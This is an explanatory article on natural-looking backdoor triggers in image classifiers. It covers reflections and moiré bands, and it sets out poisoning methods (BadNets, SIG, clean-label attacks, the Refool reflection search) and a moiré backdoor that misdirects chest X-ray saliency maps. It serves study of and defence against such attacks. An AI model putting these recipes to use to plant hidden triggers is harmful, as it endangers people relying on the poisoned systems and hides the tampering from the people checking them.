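# Reflections and moiré patterns as backdoor triggers in vision models

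## What is a backdoor trigger, and what makes one natural?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects. The first backdoor triggers for image-recognition models were small patterns pasted over part of a picture. Researchers have since built triggers that look like something a camera might have recorded anyway, such as a faint reflection from a pane of glass, or moiré, the wavy bands that appear in photographs of computer screens and finely striped shirts.

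### A poisoned traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a company wants a program that recognises road signs from a car's camera. It gathers 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of sign, 5,000 of each, and each photograph has a label saying which sign it shows. Then it trains a neural network, which means adjusting the network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The company took some of the photographs itself and got the rest from contractors and the web. One contributor was an attacker, who took 300 pictures of stop signs, pasted a small yellow square onto each and labelled them "speed limit".

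Tampering with training data like this is called data poisoning, and the 300 doctored pictures are called poisoned images. The target class is the label the attacker wants the model to give to any input with the trigger, here "speed limit". The injection rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, here 0.6%.

In the other 49,700 pictures, the shape and colour of the sign predict the label. In the 300 poisoned ones, only the yellow square predicts the label, which the attacker has set to "speed limit". A network that fits both groups learns to recognise signs by their appearance unless a yellow square is present, in which case it outputs "speed limit". The attacker can then stick a yellow square on a real stop sign so that a car using the network mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

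Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained backdoored networks on a dataset of 8,612 pictures of US road signs. They tested three triggers, each a sticker about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The networks misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs bearing these stickers, respectively, as speed-limit signs, a share known as the attack success rate. Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on test images without the trigger, averaged 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

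The accuracy figures show why ordinary testing misses a backdoor. A buyer tests a network on pictures held back from training, none of which contains the trigger, so the score measures only the network's ordinary behaviour. Adding the trigger to the test pictures would expose the backdoor, but the buyer would have to know what the trigger is, and an attacker can give it any size, position and content. With the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the average largely hides. A very careful buyer might have noticed it in the figures for single classes, but only by comparing them with those of a network without the backdoor. Even this clue was missing when Gu and colleagues relabelled one digit as another in their earlier, simpler digit-recognition experiment. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

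There is a small trap in the definition of attack success rate. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right],$$

where $T(x)$ is a test image with the trigger added, $f$ is the model, $y$ is the true label and $t$ is the target class. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. The formula that Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give in their survey of the field has no such condition. Under it, a perfect model with no backdoor at all would score 10% on a test set of ten equally common classes. This hardly matters when success is near 90%, but it does matter for weak attacks and for attacks that a defence has nearly removed.

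### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

In the BadNets experiments, the attacker trained the network before handing it over, and could change the training procedure or even set the weights by hand. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced Refool, a reflection attack that assumes a much less powerful attacker. The user trains the model, while the attacker gets some images into the training data and later shows the trained model an image containing the trigger.

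Access to the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face-recognition systems with a training set of about 600,000 pictures. Adding around 50 poisoned samples, less than a hundredth of a percent, gave an attack success rate above 90%, and the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They imagined an insider on the data-collection team who could slip in a few dozen pictures unnoticed. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, mostly assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and how its owner will train it, on the grounds that most people use the same standard architectures and training methods.

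Defenders also differ in what they have access to, which limits the defences they can use. A company that trains its own model has the images and labels and can search them. Someone who downloads a finished model can probe, prune or retrain its weights, but has no training set to search. A customer who only sends pictures to an online service can screen those pictures and study the answers, but can do little else. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DEEPSWEEP*, point out that a defender who has only the infected model cannot use methods for finding poisoned training images. A defender who has the poisoned data can use both kinds of method, because they can always train a model on the data and then apply the methods meant for models.

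### Dirty labels and clean labels

The yellow-square attack above is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. It works well, but anyone who sees a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can tell the label is wrong, even if the yellow square is too faint to notice.

An inspector can find poisoned images without looking at every picture. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 images in a training set of 50,000. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its picture. About 20 of the 300 worst fits were poisoned, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random sample of 300. An investigator who saw the same pattern in the corner of those 20 mislabelled pictures would have a good idea of how to find the other 80.

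A clean-label attack removes this clue. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct. In the road-sign example, the yellow squares would go onto pictures of speed-limit signs. If the attacker again poisons 300 pictures, the in-class rate (the share of the target class that is poisoned) is 6%, while the injection rate is still 0.6%. Papers quote both figures, so a result may use either one. When Liu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class, they poisoned between 0.57% and 3.27% of the training set, depending on the dataset.

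Clean labels make the attack harder because the network can classify the poisoned images correctly without learning the trigger. It can recognize a speed-limit sign with a yellow square on it from the sign alone. Turner and colleagues tried a plain corner patch on correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, dogs and airplanes. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

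One remedy is to poison more of the target class. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) needed to poison at least 20% of it in their tests on handwritten digits, and the attack weakened rapidly below that. They put the figure for attacks with false labels at 1–4% of samples. But if every speed-limit sign in the training set carries the trigger, the network may fail to recognise one without it. When Turner and colleagues poisoned 100% of a class, the model got the whole class wrong on clean images, which any routine test would catch.

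### Four artificial triggers

Reflections and moiré bands need something to be measured against, and four older designs are the usual yardsticks.

The BadNets patch is a small fixed block of pixels that replaces part of the image. It was a sticker on road signs, and later authors have generally used a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in a corner of small photographs. Attackers normally use the patch with dirty labels.

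Chen and colleagues' blended trigger is a second picture mixed into the original image at low opacity, so that every pixel becomes a weighted average of the two. The attacker uses the same second picture in every poisoned image and gives those images false labels.

SIG, short for the signal attack of Barni and colleagues, adds faint stripes to target-class images and leaves the labels alone. To every pixel in column $j$ of an image $m$ columns wide it adds

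$$v = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f / m),$$

which gives $f$ vertical bands of strength $\Delta$. On German road signs they used six bands at a strength of 20 and described the result as almost, though not perfectly, invisible. To make the model change its answer they often had to use stronger stripes at test time than they had used in training.

Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack (CL) combines a corner patch with adversarial noise, which consists of small pixel changes computed to make a separately trained network misclassify the image. A person still sees a dog in a dog photo with this noise, but a network finds the dog hard to recognise, so during training it learns to rely on the patch instead. With 75 poisoned images, the attack passed 50% success on half of the classes, while the plain patch with correct labels had no effect with fewer than 300. The attacker needs the noise only in training,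 and the patch alone triggers the backdoor afterwards. The team tested this explanation by tracking the network's error on the poisoned images during training. The error was low with the patch and stayed high without it, so the network was relying on the patch.

### Sorting triggers

These designs differ mainly in three ways. A trigger can be local or spread over the whole image. It can be the same in every poisoned image or vary between them. It can be an object or pattern that someone added to the picture, or it can imitate the effects that optics and sensors ordinarily have on pictures.

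| Trigger | Extent | Same each time? | What it is | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | local | fixed | pasted pattern or sticker | dirty |
| Blended image | whole image | fixed | overlaid picture | dirty |
| SIG | whole image | fixed | added stripes | clean |
| CL | local (the noise is for training only) | fixed | pasted pattern | clean |
| Reading glasses | local | one pair, seen from different angles | real object | dirty |
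| Refool | whole image | varying | imitated reflection | clean |

How much of the image a trigger covers matters even when there is no defence. Training pipelines routinely flip and crop images at random to add variety, and when Turner and colleagues did this, a patch in one corner became essentially useless, so they had to repeat it in all four corners. A trigger that covers the whole image is harder to crop away. Variation matters because a fixed trigger gives a defender one pattern to search for. Refool's attacker uses many different reflections, since real ones differ from scene to scene.

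*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that re-implements 16 attacks under common conditions, classifies Refool as invisible, global, additive, dynamic and label-consistent. The trigger covers the image (global), its values are added to the image's own (additive), it varies (dynamic), and the labels stay correct (label-consistent). "Invisible" is debatable, because a person can often see the trigger but not think about it. Only one other attack among the 16 counts as dynamic.

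This classification captures oddly little about reflections. SIG gets the same entries as Refool, except that its trigger is static. Yet SIG's stripes have nothing to do with cameras. Barni and colleagues chose a sine wave because a network could hardly detect a smoother pattern against the textures of a road-sign photograph. Wu and colleagues have no category for whether an effect occurs in ordinary photographs, even though Refool's inventors wanted a trigger that does.

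The more recent scheme of Abbasi and colleagues comes closer. It divides triggers into patches, blended triggers, semantic triggers (meaningful things in the scene, such as clothing or accessories) and input transformations, which alter the whole image. It classes Refool as an input transformation, along with attacks that warp the image slightly or exploit the way software resizes it. The boundaries are loose, though. Eyeglass frames appear both as patches and as semantic triggers, and SIG is listed as semantic although its trigger, a sine wave, depicts nothing.

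Glasses belong in a separate category from reflections because the two are natural in different senses. Chen and colleagues used an ordinary pair of reading glasses as a trigger that made a face-recognition system identify whoever wore them as the target person. Qiu and colleagues mention a backdoor triggered by green cars or cars with racing stripes, which required no change to the images. Glasses and cars are objects in the scene that a bystander can see as well as the camera can. Reflections and moiré bands form between the scene and the recorded image, when a pane of glass reflects light or a fine pattern interferes with the sensor's grid. Here, "natural-feature trigger" refers only to triggers that imitate such effects, so it excludes glasses, which are natural objects used as triggers.

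A trigger that is natural in this sense helps the attacker, since an inspector who notices a reflection has an innocent explanation for it. It should also have drawbacks. Before using their corner pixels as a trigger, Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in every clean digit, so that nothing could set off the backdoor by accident. Nobody can rule out reflections in this way, so a photograph taken through a shop window might activate the backdoor by accident. Clean training pictures that contain reflections under many different labels would also presumably train the network to ignore them.

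## How is a reflection turned into a trigger?

A camera pointed at a shop window records two scenes. Light from the display passes through the glass to the lens, and light from the street behind the photographer reflects off the glass into the lens. The sensor adds the light from both, so the photograph shows the display with a fainter picture of the street over it. An attacker can imitate this in software by adding a weakened copy of one photograph to another, unrelated one.

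### The formula and its three kinds of glass

Liu and colleagues write the operation as

$$x_{adv} = x + x_R \otimes k.$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, which serves as the scene behind the glass, $x_R$ is the reflection image, an ordinary photograph of something else, and $x_{adv}$ is the image with the trigger. The kernel $k$ is a small grid of weights, and $\otimes$ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel's value with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours, using the weights in the grid. A kernel with a single weight just dims the picture. A kernel with many weights around its centre blurs it, and a kernel with two weights some distance apart produces two overlapping copies.

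These are the three cases in Refool. The software draws the settings at random from fixed ranges each time it makes a reflection.

| Reflection | When it occurs | What $k$ does | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | reflection and background are both in focus | multiplies every pixel by an intensity $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.4 |
| Blurred | only the background is in focus | spreads each pixel over its neighbours | blur width $\sigma$ from 1 to 5 |
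| Ghosted | the glass is thick or double | adds two copies, one of them shifted | $\alpha$ from 0.15 to 0.35, shift $\delta$ from 3 to 8 |

A single pixel can show what each case does. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose the background pixel is 120 and the pixel at the same spot in the reflection image is 200.

An object reflected in a window appears as far behind the glass as it stands in front. If the subject of the photo is about that far behind the glass, the camera has both in focus and the reflection is sharp. If a pixel is 120 in the photo and 200 in the reflection, adding the reflection at an intensity of 0.2 gives 120 + 0.2 × 200 = 160. At the ends of the published range, 0.05 and 0.4, the result would be 130, which is hard to notice, and 200, which is easy to notice.

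More often the photographer focuses on what is behind the glass, and the reflection comes out blurred. For this case Liu and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, whose weights fall away smoothly with the distance $d$ from the centre:

$$g(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{(2\sigma)^2}\right).$$

The formula can't be used as written. Its weights add up to about 12.6 when $\sigma$ is 1 and to over 300 when $\sigma$ is 5, so even a dim reflection would turn most of the picture white. The paper gives no overall intensity for the blurred case, so this example assumes that the software rescales the weights to add up to 0.2, as in the sharp case. If the reflected pixel lies in the middle of a large area of 200s, the result is still 160. If it is a single bright dot on black, then with $\sigma$ at 1 only about 8% of its light stays in place, and the pixel rises from 120 to 123. The rest of the light spreads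 to the neighbouring pixels. Blurring therefore removes the fine detail from a reflection but keeps its large bright shapes, such as a window or a patch of sky.

Ghosting happens because a pane has two surfaces. Some light bounces off the front, and some enters the glass, bounces off the back and comes out slightly to one side. The second copy has its own weight, for which the paper gives no range. If that weight is 0.1, the shift is five pixels, and the reflection image has the value 80 five pixels away, the pixel's value becomes 120 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.1 × 80 = 168. Each reflected outline would appear twice in the picture, five pixels apart.

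### How close is this to real glass?

The sharp case closely resembles the blended trigger of Chen and colleagues, which averages a second picture into the first, but averaging also dims the background. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the example pixel would come to 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 200 = 136, whereas Refool's formula leaves the background at full strength and gives 160. The older trigger is arguably more realistic in this respect, since a pane that reflects a fifth of the light can let through at most four fifths.

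The software may blend the images differently from the formula. The README that Liu and colleagues published with their code names a function with three blending modes (smooth, ghost and clear) but gives no equations, so it doesn't show whether the background keeps its full strength. The *clean label* page in the documentation for TrojanVision, a software library of backdoor attacks, describes a later re-implementation of Refool that scales both the image and the reflection, with weights based on their mean values.

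Adding saved pixel values is also not the same as adding light. A sensor's raw readings are proportional to the light that falls on it, but cameras compress the bright end of the scale before saving an ordinary image file. To create realistic training examples for a program that removes reflections, *Removing Reflections from RAW Photos* (2025) combines images whose values are still proportional to light. It also accounts for differences in brightness and colour between the scenes. For instance, sunlit buildings behind the photographer are usually brighter and bluer than the storefront, and the glass then weakens their reflection.

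The size of the error is easy to estimate. A common approximation is that the amount of light is proportional to the saved value raised to the power 2.2. On that basis, a reflected pixel of 200 at an intensity of 0.2 has these effects on three backgrounds:

| Background pixel | Adding saved values (Refool's formula) | Adding the light, then saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 98 |
| 120 | 160 | 149 |
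| 230 | 270, which is above the maximum | 245 |

A real reflection shows up strongly over dark areas and almost disappears over bright ones. Refool's formula instead adds the same 40 brightness levels everywhere, so over bright areas the software has to cap the result at 255 or rescale the image.

*SIRR-LMM* (2026) lists traditional synthetic datasets that simply blend two images among the obstacles to progress in reflection removal, because they lack the physical realism that a model needs to learn from. This matters much less to an attacker who works only with image files, because the network learns whatever the software added to the training images, and the attacker can use the same software at test time. The lack of realism would matter if the attacker wanted actual glass to set off the backdoor, or if an inspector knew how reflections should look over dark and bright surfaces.

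### Choosing the reflections

Any photograph can serve as a reflection image, but some work much better than others. Liu and colleagues explain that a reflection that is too small may not work as a trigger, and one that is too strong is easier to notice. They therefore search for suitable images, starting with 5,000 candidate photographs from PascalVOC, a public collection of everyday scenes. Every candidate starts with a score of 1, and the search then proceeds in rounds.

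1. Take the 200 candidates with the highest scores. In the first round all scores are equal, so the choice is random.
2. Add each of the 200 to one training image, using one of the three kinds of reflection.
3. Train a trial model on the resulting poisoned training set.
4. Score each of the 200 by adding it to a set of validation images and counting how many the trial model assigns to the target class.
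5. Give every candidate outside the 200 the median score.

The count in step 4, for reflection number $i$, is

$$W_i = \sum_{x \in D_{val}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x + x_R^i \otimes k) = y_{adv}\right],$$

where $D_{val}$ is the validation set, $f$ is the trial model and $y_{adv}$ is the target class. The bracket counts as 1 if the model answers with the target class and as 0 otherwise. The validation set contains no images from the target class, for the same reason that the attack success rate leaves them out. The software also picks the kernel at random, so a reflection that works only when it is sharp will tend to score badly.

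Step 5 gives untested candidates the median score so that some of them can enter the next round. Suppose there are 1,000 validation images and the 200 tested reflections score between 50 and 900, with a median of 400. If the other 4,800 candidates kept their starting score of 1, none of them could ever replace even the lowest-scoring tested reflection, and the search would never get beyond its first random draw. If they got the top score instead, the next round would drop nearly all the reflections that had just done well. With a score of 400, they rank above the worse half of the tested reflections and below the better half, so about 100 good reflections stay and about 100 new ones take the remaining places.

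This works only if the median covers just the 200 reflections tested in that round. The pseudocode in the supplement to Liu and colleagues' paper uses the median of the whole score list. After the first round, 4,800 of the 5,000 scores on that list are still 1, so the median is also 1 and the search would get stuck as described above. TrojanVision's documentation has the version that makes sense, in which unused reflections get the median score of the used ones.

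Liu and colleagues found effective reflections within nine rounds. If about half of the 200 reflections change each time, nine rounds test at most around 1,000 of the 5,000 candidates, so the search finds reflections that are good enough but probably not the best available. The scores are also noisy, because each reflection appears on only one training image in a round and the trial model learns from all 200 together. A high score means that a model trained on the whole mixture responds strongly to a reflection, but it doesn't show that training on that particular reflection caused much of the response.

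The search needs a training set, but not necessarily the victim's. Liu and colleagues selected reflections on one traffic-sign dataset and reused them against the others. An attacker could do all the computationally heavy work in advance on public data, and would need access to the victim's data only to insert the finished images. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack takes more preparation for each target, because the attacker has to compute the noise separately for every poisoned image.

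### One name for several procedures

The authors' released code differs from this description in ways that affect what a "Refool" result means. The developer of TrojanVision's version reviewed the code, asked the paper's first author about the unclear parts, and listed the differences.

The largest difference between the paper and the code is the size of the candidate pool. The paper takes the 200 highest-scoring reflections from 5,000. The code is set to collect 160, often collects fewer, and then draws 200 during the attack, so some repeat and hardly any selection takes place. The draw is random, with higher-scoring reflections more likely to be picked. Neither the paper nor the code mentions a pretrained starting point for the trial model, but the first author told the developer that the team loads a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large photo collection. TrojanVision's version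 resets its trial model to a pretrained state before each round.

TrojanVision's documentation also describes how the software filters candidate reflections. It blends a photograph from one class, such as cats, into a background photograph from another, such as people. The software keeps the reflection if the blend is not too dark, the reflection makes enough of a difference, and the structural similarity between the blend and the background is around 0.7 to 0.85. Structural similarity measures how alike two images look, and identical images score 1. The lower limit excludes reflections that are too obvious, and the upper limit excludes those too faint to be useful.

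According to the same page, the original code poisons 40% of the target class in each trial and trains for 600 passes over the data, which lowers clean accuracy too much. TrojanVision's defaults are 10% and five passes. No code was released for the stage after the ranking, so the developer had to decide how to carry out the final attack and chose to use only the highest-scoring reflection. Every poisoned image therefore contains the same reflection, which removes the feature that most distinguishes Refool from a blended trigger. A defence that works against this version may only work against a fixed overlay.

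According to BackdoorBench's *attack.Refool* page, the user supplies a folder of preselected reflections, a poisoning rate and a "ghost rate" for the blended images. This keeps the variety of reflections but omits the search, so the results depend on the images in the folder.

### Planting the backdoor

To poison the data, the attacker takes a clean image from the target class, picks one of the 200 chosen reflections at random and one of the three kinds of glass, and blends the reflection into the image. The image keeps its original, correct label. The attacker repeats this until a set share of the target class has reflections, 20% in the main experiments, and then hands over the data. The victim trains on it as usual.

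As in any clean-label attack, the network could classify the poisoned images correctly without learning the trigger. Turner and colleagues overcame this with adversarial noise, but Refool adds none. It probably works because the reflection lies across the whole sign and lowers its contrast, which makes the picture harder to recognise.

The training objective shows why this would help. The loss for each image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a reflection obscures a sign so much that the network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6. The loss is then 0.51. If the network also treats the reflection as evidence for the target class and the probability rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. On a clean, easy image that already gets 0.95, the loss can hardly fall further. Turner and colleagues measured this during training for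 their patch, but Liu and colleagues did not for reflections, so it remains only a plausible explanation.

At test time the attacker adds one of the selected reflections to an image of any class. The paper counts a success only when the model predicts the target class. The README's test script reports the share $r$ of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly, and the README takes $1 - r$ as the attack success rate, which counts every wrong prediction as a success. Reflections can cause mistakes without any backdoor, and the README's rule would count those as successes too. In one example from the supplement, an ordinary classifier labelled a natural photograph of a black bear, with reflections in it, as a rocking chair with 82% confidence.

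### Why varied reflections can teach one rule

A network backdoored with Refool has to treat many different reflections as the same trigger, whereas one backdoored with BadNets has to recognise only one small square. The reflections show cats, buses and people, and some are sharp, some blurred and some doubled.

The reflections share some features. The formula only adds light, so dark areas become paler and nothing gets darker. A sharp reflection adds outlines that cut across those of the sign, and a ghosted one adds pairs of parallel edges a few pixels apart. The networks in these experiments are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. A filter that responds to doubled edges will do so wherever they appear and whatever object they belong to. The search probably also helps, because it favours reflections that a model trained on the whole mixture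 already treats as a trigger.

The network seems to do more than memorise the 200 reflections. The experiments on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs, used 4,772 training images in 13 classes, and the attacker poisoned 3.16% of them, or about 151. Drawing 151 times at random from 200 reflections produces about 106 different ones, so the network never sees the other 94 or so in training. The reported success rate was 91.67%. If the tests drew evenly on all 200 and the unseen reflections had never worked, the rate would have been at most about 53%. So, provided the experiments followed the published procedure, the network must have responded to many reflections it had not seen.

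It is less clear which reflections trigger the backdoor. Liu and colleagues write that the model gives the target class for any input that contains a reflection, but their accompanying equation covers only reflections from the selected set. Their search suggests that the broader claim is too strong, since there would be no point in ranking candidates if every reflection worked equally well. The network might have learned to respond to reflections in general, to something narrower that the selected 200 share, or to any second photograph laid over the first. Telling these apart would require testing the trained model on reflections that the search rejected, overlays that look nothing like reflections in glass, and photographs taken through a real window.

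## How is a moiré pattern turned into a trigger, and does it work?

Unlike a reflection, which adds a second scene to the photograph, moiré can appear when a single scene contains a texture too fine for the camera, such as the weave of a jacket or the pixels of a screen. The recorded image then shows broad bands that aren't in the texture. To imitate these bands, an attacker has to simulate part of the camera or at least draw something that looks similar.

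### How a sensor makes wide bands out of fine stripes

An image sensor measures light at a regular grid of points. When the brightness of a scene varies too finely for the grid to capture, the readings fit a coarser pattern equally well, and that pattern appears in the picture instead. Engineers call this aliasing. The same effect over time makes wagon wheels in old films seem to creep backwards, because the wheel turns by almost the distance between two spokes from one frame to the next.

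Each pixel in a colour camera sits behind a tiny filter and measures only one colour, so the grid for any one colour is coarser than the full pixel grid. *Moiré Attack (MA)* (Niu, Guo and Wang, 2021) describes the most common layout, the Bayer pattern, in which every two-by-two block has one red pixel, two green pixels and one blue pixel. The sensor therefore measures red only at every second pixel along a row, and likewise blue. Software later estimates the missing values from neighbouring pixels.

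Suppose a person wears a shirt with fine black and white vertical stripes, and the lens projects them onto the sensor at 0.475 cycles per pixel. One cycle is a white stripe plus a black one, so each pair covers about 2.1 pixels. The red sites lie two pixels apart, which means that they sample the shirt at 0.5 cycles per pixel. From one red site to the next, the pattern goes through 0.95 of a cycle, so each site lands a twentieth of a cycle short of where the last one did. If the first red site falls on the middle of a white stripe, the next falls almost on the middle of a white stripe too. It takes 20 red sites, or 40 pixels, to get back to the start. In general, the bands have the frequency

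$$f_{\text{band}} = |f_{\text{stripes}} - f_{\text{sites}}| = |0.475 - 0.5| = 0.025 \text{ cycles per pixel},$$

and their width is 1/0.025 = 40 pixels.

Suppose the brightness of the stripes varies smoothly between 28 and 228. The red sites at pixels 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 then read 228, 223, 209, 187, 159 and 128. The readings fall to 28 at pixel 20 and then climb again. No one could tell from these readings that the real stripes were 2.1 pixels wide.

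The blue sites sit one pixel over, almost half a cycle away, so they start on the black stripes, and blue is dark wherever red is bright. There are twice as many green sites, and together they occupy every column, so they don't produce an equally broad band. The black-and-white shirt therefore appears with alternating orange and blue bands. A real lens blurs the stripes a little before they reach the sensor, which makes the colours paler than calculated here.

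The bands change quickly when the person moves, because stepping back makes the stripes smaller on the sensor and so raises their frequency.

| Distance from the camera | Stripes (cycles per pixel) | Width of the bands |
|---|---|---|
| 3% nearer | 0.461 | about 25 pixels |
| starting point | 0.475 | 40 pixels |
| 3% farther | 0.489 | about 93 pixels |
| 5.3% farther | 0.500 | no bands, just an even tint |
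| 10% farther | 0.523 | about 44 pixels |

For someone three metres away, 3% of that distance is nine centimetres, which a person walking at a normal pace covers in about two frames of ordinary video. Leaning also changes the pattern. If the wearer leans by three degrees, the vertical bands tilt to about 44 degrees and narrow to 28 pixels. If the shirt shifts sideways by roughly one pixel, the light and dark bands swap places.

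*Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) proposes using this sensitivity to tell real footage from AI-generated video. It describes a small device with two layers of fine lines separated by a thin gap. The device produces bands that shift markedly with the camera's position, and these bands would serve as a signature of real footage. Both layers are physical objects, so a person can see the bands too, as with two overlapping fences. With the shirt, one of the two grids is inside the camera, so someone looking at the wearer sees plain stripes, and the bands appear only in the recorded image.

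A striped shirt can therefore produce many moiré patterns, so an attacker can't rely on copying a single one into the training data. The attacker needs the model to respond to patterns with different widths, angles and colours, much as Refool's network has to respond to many different reflections.

### A simulated photograph of a screen

Niu and colleagues' Moiré Attack has the most detailed simulation of moiré in this literature, but it isn't a backdoor attack. The attacker alters images at test time so that a normally trained classifier mislabels them, without tampering with the training data or the model. The work is still relevant to backdoors because it gives some idea of how moiré affects a model that doesn't have one.

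The team first photographed images on four kinds of display, including an outdoor screen and a desktop monitor, using two phones and a Sony camera from eight angles between 30 and 145 degrees. Classifiers misclassified some of the photographs. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how often this happened.

They then wrote software that goes through the same process step by step:

1. Resize the image to fit the screen.
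2. Replace each pixel with nine subpixels, three red, three green and three blue, as on a liquid-crystal display.
3. Rotate the result by a random angle of up to 45 degrees either way, and distort it slightly as a lens would.
4. Sample it through a Bayer pattern, as a sensor would.
5. Add sensor noise.
6. Fill in the missing colours and smooth away noise with standard software.

The moiré comes from steps 2 to 4, where one grid samples another at an angle. Step 2 also darkens the image, because each subpixel keeps only one of the three colours. The team photographed two monitors with an iPhone and found that real photos of screens are generally darker too.

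The attack itself takes place in step 5. A real sensor's noise is random, but here the attacker calculates it. Niu and colleagues write the task as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(g(x, \delta, \kappa)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The function $g$ is the six steps, $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is the noise, and $\kappa$ collects the other settings, such as the angle and size of the screen. $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is a score that falls as the classifier's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one sensor reading, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The software can compute how each reading affects the classifier's output, and therefore which way to change it.

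Niu and colleagues tested this on 5,000 photographs that Inception-V3, a standard image classifier, had labelled correctly. Changes of at most two brightness levels made the classifier mislabel all of them. Forcing a specific wrong answer was harder. When the team tried to make the classifier label every picture "hen", they succeeded with 87.6% of the pictures at a limit of two levels, 97.0% at four and 99.5% at eight. Without moiré, rotating the images caused errors in only 12.2% of them, and rotating and dimming them caused errors in 16.3%.

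These controls rule out rotation and darkness as the explanation, but they leave out the obvious comparison, which is moiré with ordinary random noise. Without it, the 100% figure doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the bands and how much from the calculated noise. Other results in the paper suggest that the bands do a lot of it:

- The images made to fool Inception-V3 also fooled five other networks between 92.7% and 98.2% of the time. Four conventional attacks, which use calculated noise and no moiré, managed between 11.6% and 31.2%. Noise calculated for one network rarely works this well on another, so the bands are a more likely cause.
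- After heavy JPEG compression, which wipes out much fine noise, the Moiré Attack still succeeded on 93.8% of images, against 20.5% to 49.1% for the conventional attacks.
- Four programs designed to remove moiré left the success rate at 97.4% or higher when the noise limit was four levels.

All of these figures come from edited image files. An attacker can't control the noise in someone else's camera, and Niu and colleagues concede that forcing a chosen answer may be difficult in practice. The weaker finding, that moiré confuses models that haven't trained on it, probably does carry over to real cameras. *Exploring the Impact of Moire Pattern on Deepfake Detectors* (2024) similarly reports that programs for recognising faked videos performed considerably worse on footage with moiré, which can be added to a fake by filming it on a screen. As far as the paper's authors know, all of these detectors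 had trained only on images and videos without moiré.

Moiré backdoors are therefore as hard to measure as reflection backdoors, since a moiré pattern alone can cause mistakes. With a classifier, it helps to count only answers in the target class. That doesn't help when the attack aims to make the model miss something, because the pattern could cause the same miss without a backdoor. The only way to tell the two causes apart is to run a model trained without the backdoor on the same moiré images.

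### Moving the explanation on a chest X-ray

Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, built a moiré backdoor that changes a model's saliency map, a picture showing how much each part of the image contributed to the model's answer. The backdoor is meant to leave the answer itself unchanged. A doctor using a program to read chest X-rays, for example, might check this map to see which part of the lung led to the program's diagnosis, and would learn to trust the map if it highlighted the right spot on ordinary images. With the trigger present, the diagnosis would stay the same, but the map would highlight the wrong place.

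The trigger is much simpler than Niu and colleagues' simulation. It comes from CheXphoto, a public collection of software and pictures that shows how X-rays look when photographed with a phone. The software draws semi-transparent parallel lines, warps them and lays them over the X-ray, without modeling a screen or a sensor. Fang and Choromanska explain moiré as a mismatch between the camera's shutter speed and the screen's refresh rate. This timing mismatch can put dark bars across even a blank screen, and it's a different process from the aliasing of fine textures. The drawn lines don't come from either process, although they look a bit like the results of both. The published algorithm also adds one fixed pattern to every poisoned image, which makes the trigger closer to Chen and colleagues' blended picture than to the shifting bands on a shirt.

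Poisoned data alone can't plant this backdoor. A training set contains images and labels, and no label says where the saliency map should point. So the attacker has to train the model and then publish it for others to download, as in the BadNets experiments. Fang and Choromanska start from a finished, honest model and keep training it on a mixture of clean and triggered X-rays, with a different loss for each kind:

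$$\mathcal{L}_{clean} = \frac{\beta \mathcal{L}_c + \alpha \mathcal{L}_s}{\alpha + \beta + 1}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{poisoned} = \frac{\beta \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_p}{\alpha + \beta + 1}.$$

Both formulas contain $\mathcal{L}_c$, the ordinary penalty for a wrong diagnosis, so the model is trained to diagnose correctly with or without the lines. On clean images, $\mathcal{L}_s$ penalises any difference between the new saliency map and the map from the model without the backdoor. On triggered images, $\mathcal{L}_p$ pushes the map away from where it should be. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of these terms.

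The targeted version of $\mathcal{L}_p$ rewards the model for a map that highlights only the border of the image, where there is rarely anything to see. The non-targeted version pushes the scores of the spots that the clean model found most important towards zero, regardless of which parts of the image replace them.

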